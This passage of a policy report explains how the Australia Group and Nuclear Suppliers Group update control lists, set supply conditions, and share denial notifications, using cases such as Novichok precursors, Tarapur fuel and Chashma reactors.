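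Most work on the control lists happens below the plenary level. In the Australia Group, technical experts review new technologies, and licensing and policy officials then decide on list changes at the Implementation Meeting, usually without needing the plenary's approval. In the NSG, a standing committee can refer questions to the Technical Experts Group, which advises on entries to add, delete or update. Members created the expert group in 2013, at the end of a three-year review of both nuclear lists that produced 54 amendments.

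### Novichok, from Salisbury to the precursor list

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibited any use of such a poison, but its schedules of restricted chemicals did not yet include the Novichoks.

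At their 2019 plenary, Australia Group members agreed to hold an extra meeting before the next one, partly to discuss the "possible listing" of Novichok precursors. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention moved faster, adding the Novichoks and other compounds to the treaty's schedules on 27 November 2019. Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents to list of closely controlled* reported that this was the first addition since the convention came into force more than two decades earlier.

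Officials from the Australia Group's members met in Bratislava on 6 February 2020 and recommended precursors to add to the group's control list. The group then used a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a set date. No member objected, and the chair announced the decision on 28 February (Australia Group, 2020). It added 24 chemicals, raising the total from 65 to 89, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds Australia Group Decisions to Commerce Control List* (2020). Each member then had to change its own rules to give the decision legal force. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers controls on dual-use exports, did so with effect from 17 June.

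The listing came 23 months after the poisoning, and American exporters had to comply after 27 months. Almost all of the 23 months passed before the Bratislava meeting, since the formal decision took only 22 days.

The treaty's 193 members acted before the much smaller Australia Group. One likely reason is that the treaty conference dealt with finished nerve agents, which have no market. ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* recorded that Australia's safeguards office had consulted industry and found no current or past interest in producing, processing or consuming them. The new rule would cost Australian companies nothing. The Australia Group had to choose among ingredients, some of which are also sold for other uses.

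In 2023 Australia Group members noticed that they had left out a chemical useful for making some of the 24 precursors they had listed earlier, and added it. They could avoid such omissions by controlling whole families of chemicals that share a structure. Family-wide controls could be harder to enforce, though, because a customs officer can look up a named chemical but may need a chemist to decide whether an unfamiliar compound belongs to a family.

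The listing could do little to constrain Russia, which the members hold responsible. In its June 2026 statement, the Australia Group described the use of such agents against people like the Skripals as part of a "historical pattern by Russia". A government that already knows how to make Novichoks and has its own chemical industry does not depend on imported ingredients. The controls are more useful against others who might try to copy it.

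### Keeping up with new machines

Australia Group members can control equipment because of how it might be misused, without waiting for an attack. They did this with automated peptide synthesisers, which build peptides (short chains of amino acids) for research and drug development. Newer models work faster and make longer chains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) explains that, without controls, these machines might be used to make toxins that members already restrict.

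The proposal took a little over two years to become American law. The bureau asked for public comments in September 2022 and received five, then proposed a control in April 2023 and received no comments. It published both notices partly to inform discussions in the Australia Group, whose members agreed on the new entry at their June 2024 plenary. The American rule took effect on 23 December 2024, and the bureau expected it to lead to about 40 licence applications a year.

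The entry covers machines that are at least partly automated and can make one millimole or more of peptide, counted across their largest compatible reaction vessels. This threshold measures quantity, although the argument for the control was mainly about speed and peptide length. Drafters often have to use a property that officials can check in place of the one that concerns them. They probably did so here for convenience, since a manufacturer can state a machine's capacity on a data sheet, but the length of chain it can produce also depends on the operator's chemistry.

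Commercial innovation can also make an entry obsolete. The old entry for centrifugal separators, which extract cells from liquid, covered only those that had polished steel or titanium parts and could be sterilised with steam. Manufacturers then began selling separators with disposable parts for the pharmaceutical industry. These did not need steam sterilisation, so the entry did not cover them, even though the group judged their potential for misuse comparable. Members rewrote the text in early 2024 to include them.

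Countries can interpret a control differently even when it sets a numerical threshold. The Australia Group's entry for toxic gas monitors applied to devices that could detect certain chemicals at concentrations below 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre. At a 2023 meeting, members found that they were using different criteria to judge monitors. The entry did not specify how to treat an instrument whose background noise was close to the limit. The group had to define a "minimum detection limit" in statistical terms so that every country would interpret the entry the same way.

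The most recent changes have been small. At its fortieth-anniversary plenary in Sydney, the Australia Group (2025) agreed to update and add to its lists, and members reported further updates in June 2026. They discussed the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence at both meetings, but neither statement announces a control on it. The NSG's members reaffirmed the relevance of their lists at their 2025 plenary in Cape Town, as Argentina reported to the NPT review conference. They also changed an entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it through a turbine. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's slides for the conference say the new temperature range reflects how the machines operate and the entry now mentions helium. The NSG can evidently still agree on technical corrections, although disputes since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine have made its other business harder.

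### What lists do well

Companies can check a published list in advance to see which sales need permission. Most use a national list that combines the groups' lists with other controls, such as the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), whose dual-use part runs from nuclear materials through electronics to computers. For officials, the Australia Group publishes the *Common Control List Handbooks* in two volumes, one on chemical items and one on biological items.

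Countries outside the groups can copy the lists too. Brockmann names the Philippines and Singapore among states with advanced export controls that have adopted the Australia Group's lists. Copying widens coverage without making agreement harder, as adding members usually does, because a country that copies a list gains no veto over later changes. But that country may still sell to buyers the members would refuse, and its list will gradually go out of date if the government doesn't update it.

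Members can also be slow to adopt agreed changes. The NSG posts these on its website every year but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years, most recently on 21 April 2026. Each government may act on either version, so one member could have adopted a 2023 change that year while another waited until 2026. The United States adopted changes from the NSG's June 2019 and June 2022 plenaries in a single rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, so it took at least three years to adopt the 2019 changes. Until the slower members catch up, a buyer may be able to get a newly controlled item from one of them without a licence.

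### Where lists fail

Because the control lists are published, a buyer can order something just below a threshold. The Australia Group controls fermenters, the tanks in which companies grow micro-organisms, from 20 litres upwards, but several smaller ones may do the work of a larger one. In separate guidelines for raising awareness in industry, the group asks companies to look out for aggregate orders of fermenters below 20 litres. This depends on a salesperson noticing something odd, and it does not help if the buyer spreads the order among several suppliers. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these purchases, but it would also affect many more university laboratories. Performance thresholds for AI chips have the same problem.

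Know-how is harder to control than equipment, since an engineer can explain a process over the telephone without anything passing through customs. Both groups' lists include technology, and the Australia Group's definition extends to training, consulting and spoken advice. However, the Australia Group exempts public-domain information and basic scientific research, and applies its technology controls only as far as national law allows. Few scientists would accept stricter controls, and vaccine laboratories need much of the knowledge that a biological weapons programme needs.

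It is hard to decide when to list a technology that is still changing quickly. Brockmann points out that a control needs stable technical characteristics, which a new field may not have yet. Governments may also hesitate because they want to support research and don't want to give up a promising market before they agree on the danger. Many prefer to warn companies and rely on catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods, until they can write a workable entry. This is sensible, but a common control would be easiest to coordinate in the first few years of a new technology, because that is when the fewest countries can supply it.

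### Rare equipment and common chemicals

How well a list works also depends on the market for the goods on it. A centrifuge plant or a set of reactor fuel tubes has few makers and few plausible buyers. Each order is large and made to specification, so an official can examine it closely. A buyer who is refused may have no other supplier, and if the members include most of the makers, listing the item can come close to controlling its supply.

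Some controlled chemicals have ordinary commercial uses. The Australia Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) includes sodium fluoride, an ingredient of many toothpastes. The Australian safeguards office, ASNO, notes in its guidance for importers that one precursor of sulphur mustard is widely used as a solvent in inks, and that a nerve agent precursor is also used as a flame retardant. Inspecting a drum of such a chemical does not reveal its intended use, and traders can mix it, relabel it or sell it on. The chemical can also be difficult to identify, because the standard registry numbers that customs officers use can differ between forms of the same substance, and a mixture may have its own number.

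Listing a common chemical therefore gives officials a reason to ask who is buying it, but does not keep it scarce. To answer, officials have to rely on what they know about the customer. The Australia Group has still gone well beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention, since its precursor list gives a treaty schedule number for only 40 of the 91 chemicals.

Chloropicrin is a soil fumigant and a choking agent. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Australia Group called for strict controls on its export in response to allegations that it had been used as a weapon in Ukraine. Yet chloropicrin is not on the group's own precursor list of October 2025. The reason is technical, as chloropicrin is itself a weapon rather than an ingredient, and Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention already includes it. That schedule is for chemicals with large-scale industrial uses, and the treaty's restrictions on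 them have to leave room for ordinary trade.

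## Safeguards conditions in the nuclear group and case-by-case licensing in the Australia Group

A control list specifies which goods need a licence but not who may buy them. For trigger-list items, NSG members have agreed to sell only to buyers that meet fixed conditions. Australia Group members have agreed to assess the risk of each sale and refuse those that look too risky. Because the NSG's conditions are fixed, a member can be accused of breaking them. Most NSG members accused Russia of doing so when it sold fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, and the United States accused China when it offered Pakistan more reactors at Chashma.

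### The conditions for nuclear sales

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) set conditions for sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state. The NPT defines these states as all countries that had not tested a nuclear device before 1967, which includes India and Pakistan even though they have nuclear weapons.

As under the original guidelines, the buyer's government must rule out any explosive use and protect the goods against theft. It must also promise to pass them on only to recipients that give the same assurances. To pass on the most sensitive goods, such as enrichment plants and weapons-usable material, it also needs the original supplier's consent.

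The most demanding condition, in force since 1992, is full-scope safeguards. The buyer must already have an IAEA agreement that covers all nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities. Without such an agreement, a country could run its inspected power stations on imported uranium and save its own uranium for reactors that nobody inspects.

The guidelines also require a buyer to promise that, if it later ends its safeguards agreement, it will put the supplied items under a separate IAEA agreement. If the IAEA can no longer inspect, the two governments should work out their own checks, and if the buyer rejects those, the supplier can ask for its goods back. According to the NSG's history in the IAEA circular, members strengthened these fallback arrangements in 2005, two years after North Korea withdrew from the NPT.

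A buyer that meets every condition still has no right to the sale. Under the "non-proliferation principle" of 1994, a supplier must also be satisfied that the export would not contribute to proliferation, so it can refuse a treaty member it doesn't trust. Members can add national conditions too. Canada, for example, requires a say over whether a customer reprocesses its spent Canadian fuel, as Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko describe in *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (2007).

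Before 1992 only a few members, including Canada and the United States, insisted on full-scope safeguards. McGoldrick recalls in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that Argentina and Brazil played suppliers off against each other by giving lucrative contracts to those that did not insist on them. Once all members required full-scope safeguards, they no longer competed in this way, at least for new contracts.

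The full-scope safeguards condition directly affected few buyers. In August 2006, 42 non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had no full-scope agreement in force, but Anthony and colleagues note that most had little or no nuclear activity. Far fewer countries had significant unsafeguarded programmes, and one of them, India, was a large potential customer.

### Restraint on enrichment and reprocessing

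The NSG has stricter terms for enrichment and reprocessing plants. Until 2011 the guidelines asked members to do little more than "exercise restraint" in selling them. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that members refuse to sell them to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. He was reacting to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

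McGoldrick thinks the proposal didn't address the problem it was meant to solve. Khan's network operated outside the NSG, and no member had transferred such technology to a country that lacked it since the 1970s. The proposal did start an argument inside the group, though, as some members feared it would limit their commercial options and others thought it would widen the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

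After four years of debate, members had a draft in November 2008 that replaced Bush's ban with criteria. A few still objected to a clause asking suppliers to consider whether a sale might harm the buyer's stability and security. Meanwhile the G8 countries, which included several of the main holders of enrichment technology, agreed in 2009 to apply the draft themselves for a year, and they renewed the pledge in 2010. The whole group finally amended its guidelines in 2011, in a text that the Istanbul think tank EDAM (2012) reproduced. The current version of the paragraph has no stability test and leaves "any relevant factors" to each supplier's discretion. A buyer must, at a minimum:

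- belong to the NPT and comply with it fully;
- have no unresolved finding by the IAEA of a serious safeguards breach;
- follow the NSG guidelines and have told the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls;
- sign an agreement with the supplier on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer;
- commit itself to agreed standards of physical protection;
- commit itself to IAEA safety standards and follow international safety conventions.

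The buyer also needs an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. For now, a regional accounting arrangement approved by the IAEA's board is accepted instead. This alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, NSG members that have a joint accounting agency and, as of 2007, had taken no steps towards a protocol.

Even a buyer that qualifies should get an enrichment plant as a "black box", which it can run but not copy. Suppliers should avoid sharing the plant's design and manufacturing technology as far as practicable. Paragraph 7(c) exempts partners jointly developing an enrichment method that had not been shown to work on a significant scale by the end of 2008. The exemption lasts until they are about to deploy a prototype. Members review the enrichment arrangements every five years to account for changes in technology and commercial practice.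 The review they endorsed in 2024 found no need to change paragraph 7(c), as Tropepi told the NPT conference.

These criteria are weak evidence of how members behave under pressure, because members gave up few planned sales by adopting them. Shortly before their adoption, McGoldrick could name only South Korea as a country that lacked the technology and was actively seeking it.

### How the Australia Group decides

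The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set no minimum condition for a buyer's country. Each member promises to refuse an export if it judges that the buyer intends the item for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Such exports "will be denied", which is firmer than the "should" mostly used in the NSG's guidelines, but the decision remains the government's "sole and sovereign judgment".

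The guidelines give a non-exhaustive list of eight factors for that judgment. Officials look at the people in the deal, including any record of clandestine procurement, any earlier refusal or diversion, and the brokers' credibility. They consider the buyer's country, its chemical and biological activities, its export controls and the treaties that apply to it. They ask whether the item suits its declared use, how much it could add to a weapons programme and whether terrorists might get hold of it.

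Treaty membership is only one consideration in Australia Group licensing, whereas a missing safeguards agreement normally rules out a trigger-list sale under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. An Australia Group member could approve a reaction vessel for a reputable drug company in a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, and refuse the same vessel to a suspicious trader in a country that has signed every relevant treaty. Members can also speed up licences for destinations whose non-proliferation record they consider consistently excellent.

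The Australia Group's terms for re-export are looser than the NSG's. Before approving a sale, a member should satisfy itself that the buyer doesn't intend to re-export the item or that the buyer's government would control any re-export under the same guidelines, or else obtain a promise that the buyer will ask for the member's consent first. An NSG member that sells an enrichment plant must always have the right to consent to its re-export.

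Nuclear suppliers can all check whether a country is under IAEA safeguards, so they can rely on that when deciding on exports. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so suppliers have no equivalent check on a buyer of fermenters. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but with 193 members, banning sales to non-members would exclude almost no countries.

For dual-use items, which Part 2 of its guidelines covers, the NSG uses a method similar to the Australia Group's. An exporting government can allow the sale of a machine tool to a car factory in a country without full-scope safeguards if it is satisfied about how the tool will be used. Officials weigh the stated end use, the item's importance for nuclear purposes, the assurances offered and the buyer's record. In 2005, NSG members made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion of supply for nuclear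 goods, but only "a factor for consideration" for dual-use ones.

### Russian fuel for Tarapur

American companies built two reactors at Tarapur, India, in the late 1960s. The IAEA inspected them but not all of India's other nuclear sites. The United States supplied their fuel until 1980, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. France then supplied it until 1991, when it decided to sell only to countries with full-scope safeguards. China agreed to supply fuel in 1995, before it joined the NSG, but stopped after India's nuclear tests of 1998.

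India turned to Russia, which had written the NSG's 1992 condition into its own law without exceptions. On 7 May 2000, just after Vladimir Putin became president, Russia amended the law to add an exception already in the NSG guidelines. The exception allows exports to a country without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, if suppliers consider them "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and the facilities are under safeguards. On 16 August 2000 a Russian company agreed to supply about 58 tonnes of low-enriched uranium fuel pellets, and the Russian atomic energy ministry invoked the exception.

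According to the State Department statement *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker, 2001), the "overwhelming majority" of NSG members objected at a meeting that December. Anthony and colleagues name Belarus as the only member that did not join the criticism. Russia's atomic energy minister, Evgeny Adamov, publicly hinted that Moscow might leave the group if it kept causing problems for Russian nuclear trade. Deliveries began in mid-February 2001. On 16 February the State Department called the shipment a violation and urged Russia to cancel the arrangement.

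Russia's argument had some basis in the text, since the reactors already existed and were under safeguards. But every reactor needs fuel, so if fuel counts as essential for safe operation, members can keep supplying any safeguarded reactor already built, and the 1992 condition covers little beyond new plants. The safety argument is also weaker because an operator that runs out of fuel can shut the reactor down.

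Russia suspended supplies in 2004 and announced that December that it would not resume them. It reversed that decision after July 2005, when Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced plans for civil nuclear trade between the United States and India. In March 2006 Russia notified the NSG that it would again supply Tarapur under the safety exception. India's Ministry of External Affairs said that month, in *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs* (2006), that the fuel would keep the plant running safely and provide "much needed electricity" to the western grid, although the exception doesn't mention electricity. A senior American official, quoted in the news report *Russia ignores U.S., delivers nuclear fuel to India*, saw "no immediate safety concern" at Tarapur, though he thought one could arise within a year or two.

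Washington objected much more mildly this time. Rediff's *US objects to Russian fuel for Tarapur* (2006) quoted the American spokesman as acknowledging that India needed fuel but saying that supply deals should follow steps India had not yet taken. Edward Markey, a congressman who opposed the American deal with India, explained in remarks carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the United States could not plausibly tell others not to ship nuclear material to India while preparing to do so itself. The fuel arrived, and other NSG members put up little opposition, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017). In 2008 the NSG exempted India from the full-scope condition, so Russia no longer needed the safety argument.

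The wording of the exception had made all this easier, because a supplier that uses it should inform the other members and consult them "if appropriate", but does not need their approval. In 2006 a journalist asked whether Russia could go ahead unilaterally. The Indian spokesman was right about the procedure when he answered that Russia had notified the group and identified the clause.

### Chinese reactors for Chashma

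The other gap in the 1992 condition is a "grandfather clause" that exempts "agreements or contracts" from 3 April 1992 or earlier. For a country that joined later, the cut-off is the date it joined.

Russia had already relied on this clause to build two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, under an agreement that Mikhail Gorbachev and Rajiv Gandhi signed in November 1988. The United States asked to see a commercial contract for the reactors from before 1992. Russia did not produce one, and the project went ahead. Experts still disagree about the 1988 agreement, which Anthony and colleagues treat as a qualifying sale and McGoldrick calls a general framework with no commitment to supply anything.

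When China joined the NSG in 2004, it gave the other members a declaration of its existing projects. The only reactors listed were two at Chashma, both under a 1991 cooperation agreement with Pakistan: a 300-megawatt reactor already delivered and a 325-megawatt one that China had recently promised. In 2006, however, Pakistani officials said that China intended to export more reactors and would announce them only after India and the United States had approved their own agreement. In 2010, China confirmed that it would supply Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and told the NSG that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them.

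The dispute depends on what counts as an agreement. China held that a general cooperation pact from before it joined covered reactors it sold years later, while the United States wanted evidence of a specific earlier commitment. The phrase "agreements or contracts" gives China's reading some support, but the rest of the policy counts against it. The members' 1992 declaration covered all "significant, new nuclear exports", and the guidelines tell suppliers with older agreements to strive to add full-scope safeguards to them as early as possible. If a framework pact can cover any number of future reactors, the exemption could last indefinitely. The best evidence against China's reading is its own 2004 declaration, which did not mention two more reactors even though it was the natural place to do so.

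The United States formally contested the sale from 2010. China provided no proof of an earlier contract, and by 2017 members had stopped actively pursuing the matter at their meetings. By then China was also setting up more nuclear plants in Pakistan, including at Karachi. McGoldrick had recommended that members together press China to request an exemption, which they would then reject. He thought expelling China would serve no purpose, and the NSG has no procedure for doing so or for settling disputes over what its guidelines mean. His plan would have put China clearly in the wrong, but China had no reason to request an exemption it expected members to refuse.

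### Which design coordinates better

Russia's other dealings with India suggest that the full-scope condition could restrain a large supplier that wanted a contract, even though it did not stop supplies to Tarapur and Chashma. Exports to India had helped the Russian nuclear industry survive the 1990s, when it had almost no orders at home, and India had room for six more Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Instead of building them straight away, Russia proposed making India an "associate member" of the NSG and lobbied for a special arrangement. In 2003 it offered to moor floating power stations with Russian crews off the Indian coast and sell India only the electricity. In 2006 the head of its atomic energy agency was still saying that Russia would invest in India's nuclear industry only once the restrictions were lifted. Russia would probably not have gone to such trouble if it had considered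 the rule empty. Its restraint was weakening by 2007, when it signed another reactor deal with India a year before the exemption.

The firm condition also made it easier for members to object together. In December 2000 they could object because India lacked full-scope safeguards, which nobody disputed, without having to agree about India's intentions or the quality of its export controls. Russia still went ahead with the shipment, but had to defend it as an exception to the rule.

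A comparable accusation would be hard to make in the Australia Group. If one member refuses to sell a freeze-dryer to a vaccine institute and another is willing to, both may have considered the same eight factors and the same facts but weighed them differently. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that the second government did not believe its own assessment. Finding few breaches is therefore poor evidence that members make the same decisions.

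Case-by-case discretion still has a good defence, because it lets officials act on what they know about a particular buyer. That knowledge matters more than the buyer's country when the goods are common and there are many customers. Iraq was in the NPT and under safeguards while it diverted dual-use imports, so a test based on treaty status would have allowed those sales. Discretion also spares members from creating public exceptions that others can cite. The Arms Control Association (March 2006) warned that the proposed exemption for India could lead suppliers to ignore the NSG's guidelines, as it said Russia had already done.

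The NSG's firm conditions are also hard to tighten, because any change to its guidelines needs unanimous consent. Members have discussed requiring an Additional Protocol for all trigger-list sales. McGoldrick argued that this would benefit every state and should not be controversial. Anthony and colleagues saw a risk that buyers might turn to suppliers outside the group or learn to make the goods themselves. The 2023 guidelines require the protocol only for enrichment and reprocessing. Australia Group governments license exports case by case, so one that becomes worried about a country can start refusing its orders the next day.

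For specifically nuclear goods, the NSG's firm safeguards condition is the better way to coordinate. It ended competition over safeguards on most new sales, and the worst disputes came from exceptions that a member could invoke on its own authority. Members could have tightened these exceptions by requiring prior consent for safety supplies and a closed list of old contracts from each new member. However, Russia would have had to agree to both changes, and China to any made after 2004. The Australia Group has no equivalent of safeguards on which to base such a condition. Its members can apply the same factors and still reach different licensing decisions, so they need to know which buyers the others have refused.

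## Sharing refusals and the rule against undercutting

A government that refuses a doubtful sale achieves little if the buyer can place the same order in another member country. In both groups, a member that refuses a licence should send the others a confidential notice of the refusal, called a denial notification. Under the no-undercut rule, the others promise to consult that member before they approve essentially the same sale. The rule can work only if members report their refusals, but American auditors found in 2002 that about half the members of some supplier groups had never reported one.

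### From one refusal to the next application

Suppose a company in country B applies to export a glass-lined reaction vessel to a trading firm, and B's officials refuse because they suspect a chemical weapons programme. B notifies the Australia Group's chair, and the other members receive the notice. Some months later, a company in country A applies to sell the same firm a similar vessel. A's officials should find B's notice and consult B before they grant a licence. B's officials can explain why they refused, and A's may know something that settles the matter, such as who will really use the vessel. A then decides for itself whether to grant the licence.

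The Australia Group's guidelines apply this rule to an export that is "essentially identical" to the refused one. For materials, this means "the same biological agent or chemical", and for equipment it means "the same or similar specifications and performance being sold to the same consignee". Because the definition covers similar equipment, a buyer can't escape the rule by choosing a slightly different model. The condition about the consignee, the party that receives the goods, is easier to evade, because a buyer can order again through a new front company. An alert official may connect the two orders, but the definition doesn't require anyone to consult about the second.

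The duty to consult ends when the refusal expires or the refusing government rescinds it. The guidelines do not say how long a refusal lasts. They also leave out refusals of unlisted goods under national catch-all provisions, though they encourage members to share relevant ones.

The NSG's procedure covers its dual-use list. According to the group's history in the IAEA circular, members exchange notices of their refusals and do not approve "transfers of such items" without first consulting the state that issued the notice. The history doesn't explain how similar the second order must be, nor does it give an expiry period. But the NSG's guidelines for trigger-list items refer to "active" denial notifications, so some notices evidently lapse. Under those guidelines, suppliers should also be especially restrained about sensitive nuclear exports to a state if more than one member has an active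 notice against organisations on its territory. If more than one member has refused to export machine tools to such organisations, for example, those refusals can count against a later request for enrichment technology.

Trigger-list sales need a no-undercut rule less, because members normally can't sell to a country that lacks a safeguards agreement. The *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* call for suppliers to tell each other about planned refusals as well as approvals of sales under the safety exception.

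Members of both groups have promised to consult the government that refused a sale, but they can still approve the sale over its objections. This is much weaker than the veto that COCOM members had over each other's exports, but stronger than the practice in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The US General Accounting Office's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002) reports that Wassenaar members had no duty to consult and only had to tell the others after undercutting them.

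### When each group adopted the rule

The NSG's members adopted their rule at Warsaw on 3 April 1992, together with the dual-use list. A working group formed at the March 1991 meeting had met four times and agreed on draft texts at Interlaken, according to *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023), an archive's summary of British diplomatic papers. The negotiators put the rules on notification and consultation in a memorandum of understanding, separate from the guidelines the IAEA publishes. *Pages 41-43 from FCO 177-101* (2023), a summary from the same archive, explains that an IAEA circular was poorly suited to creating obligations among the suppliers.

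In its public statement from Warsaw, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) cited the need to keep commercial competition from compromising its members' shared aims. That July, Douglas Hogg, a British foreign office minister, told Parliament that the 27 members intended to bring the arrangements into effect by the end of the year (Hansard, 1992).

The Australia Group's rule is harder to date. GAO treated the reporting of refusals as an established expectation from 1996 and listed the no-undercut rule as in force in October 2002. The 2015 guidelines place the rule among provisions that apply only to members, so an adherent that follows the guidelines and control lists does not promise to consult anyone before taking an order that a member has refused.

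### What a penalty does to the two-supplier game

In the earlier game, an order was worth 10, proliferation cost each supplier 8, and a supplier that sold alone came out 2 ahead. Suppose now that undercutting a notified refusal costs the seller 3, through a damaged reputation or pressure from other governments. The payoffs, with A's first, become:

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −8, −1 |
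| **A sells** | −1, −8 | −3, −3 |

If B refuses, A now does better by refusing too, because it gets 0 instead of −1. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, so joint refusal becomes stable. Joint selling also remains stable. When both sell, neither incurs the penalty because neither has undercut a refusal, while a supplier that switched to refusing alone would drop from −3 to −8. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side will refuse if it is sure enough that the other will.

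If the penalty is small, A must be nearly certain that B will refuse before refusing is the better choice. If A thinks B will refuse with probability p, A expects −8(1 − p) from refusing and (2 − c)p − 3(1 − p) from selling, where c is the penalty. Refusing is better only when p is above 5/(c + 3). A must therefore be at least 83% confident in B if the penalty is 3, but only 50% confident if it is 7.

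A prompt notice solves this problem. If B refuses first and A reads the notice before deciding, A refuses too. B expects A to match its choice and knows that both would end up at −3 if they sold, so B refuses. But a notice that arrives after A has issued its licence has no such effect. And if the penalty is below 2, a prompt notice may do harm, because A learns from it that a rival has dropped out and the whole order is available.

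### Who would impose the penalty

Neither group can punish a member for undercutting, so any response is left to other governments, which usually make a diplomatic protest. GAO counted at least 34 American protests to 11 other members of the four supplier groups between 1998 and 2002, each questioning whether a proposed export fitted the member's commitments. The State Department could not say whether the exports it had protested against went ahead. The heaviest pressure in that period came in December 2000, when 32 of the NSG's 34 members objected to Russia's fuel sale to Tarapur, but Russia went ahead. That case concerned a safeguards condition rather than an undercut refusal, but it is a fair guide to how little a protest deters a large supplier.

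Other members also cannot object to undercutting unless they know about it. In 2002, members of both groups reported refusals but not approvals. If A ignored B's notice and licensed the sale without telling the other members, the reporting system would not have revealed it. A State Department official told GAO that this did not matter because members were "self-policing" and the rule rested on trust.

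The State Department was inconsistent about whether NSG members should share information on approved exports. The United States proposed in May 2002 that members report approvals, and on 11 October a senior State Department official said that sharing them would help to monitor the no-undercut rule. Five days later, in its formal reply to the auditors, the department saw no use in sharing more of this information. Other NSG members worried about revealing companies' commercial secrets. The proposal had evidently not succeeded by 2019, when Brockmann named Wassenaar as the only group whose members shared information on granted licences. Even Wassenaar's reports were of little help in 2002, because members aggregated the data too heavily for anyone to spot an undercut.

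In the game, the penalty needed to deter a lone sale rises when detection is poor. If members discover only one undercut in four, the penalty must exceed 8 instead of 2. The most likely informant may be the company that lost the order to a foreign rival, since it has good reason to complain.

### Where members exchange information

Members also meet to discuss buyers and methods that no single notice would reveal. The NSG's Information Exchange Meeting takes place before each annual plenary, and its chair also reports to the plenary on behalf of the NSG's Licensing and Enforcement Experts Meeting. These meetings had forerunners in the 1990s. According to a page archived by the Federation of American Scientists, a plenary in Helsinki set up a separate working group on information exchange, and members held two consultations a year on dual-use goods.

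The Australia Group has an Information Exchange and an Enforcement Exchange. According to a slide presentation, *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020), the group's experts compare case studies, discuss proliferation trends and get to know their foreign counterparts when they meet. These contacts may matter as much as the formal rule, because an official who knows whom to call can ask about a buyer before any government has refused to supply it.

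How much members tell each other about a refusal depends on how far they trust every other member. A bare notice reveals little. The reasons for a refusal are more useful to another licensing officer, but they may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and a government friendly with the buyer could warn it. Each new member adds to this risk. The NSG's negotiators understood the problem in 1991, and *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* notes that their memorandum let members block "undesirable governments" from taking part. The NSG's 1997 plenary made the memorandum available to anyone, according to the record of a seminar held by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1997), but the notices remain confidential.

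Members also disagree about which countries are dangerous. Experts told GAO that Russia had blocked several proposals in the supplier groups it belonged to, including one to put more information into denial notifications.

In 2002 the Australia Group had a slower system for sharing refusals than the NSG, although its more like-minded membership should make it easier to share secrets. The NSG had used an electronic network since about 1993, while the Australia Group still delivered notices on paper. American officials were uneasy about an electronic system for the Australia Group because much of the material would be classified. This may mean that its members were including more intelligence in their exchanges than NSG members were, and accepting slower delivery in order to do so.

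### What the auditors found in 2002

GAO's staff worked on their review from August 2001 to September 2002. They examined the lists of denial notifications in all four supplier groups, interviewed officials from eight governments and obtained written answers from others. They also compared American refusals with what the United States had reported. They could not do the same for other countries because they had no access to those countries' licensing records.

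| GAO's findings, 2002 | NSG | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a refusal | None ("prompt") | None |
| Share of refusals reported late | Could not be measured | Could not be measured |
| Unreported American refusals | None identified | 27 |
| Passing notices to members | 2 days on average, electronically | Weekly, on paper |
| Time for US officials to find old notices | Minutes | 6 months |

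GAO could not measure lateness because members recorded dates in different ways. An NSG member might enter the day it refused the licence or the day it sent the notice. GAO did find that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had deadlines, filed on time in only about 36% of cases, but that is not direct evidence about the other groups. One group's chair said that even a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another source. The United States waited to report a refusal until the exporter had finished or given up its appeal.

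The 27 unreported refusals, from 1996 onwards, concerned exports of goods on the Australia Group's lists to countries including China, India and Syria. Fifteen were for chemicals that could serve as precursors. The State Department argued that it had not needed to report the refusals because it had refused the exports for reasons other than chemical or biological proliferation. The group's secretariat disagreed and said members should report every refusal of a listed item. The department's own files weakened its argument by showing that officials had reviewed 13 of the 27 for chemical and biological weapons concerns. Five more involved buyers whom the United States had already reported.

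The other governments may have had worse records of reporting refusals. The share of members that had never reported one ranged from 45% in one supplier group to 65% in another, and even 45% meant at least 15 governments. GAO did not say which groups. Three countries had issued 66% of the 951 refusal notices across all four groups.

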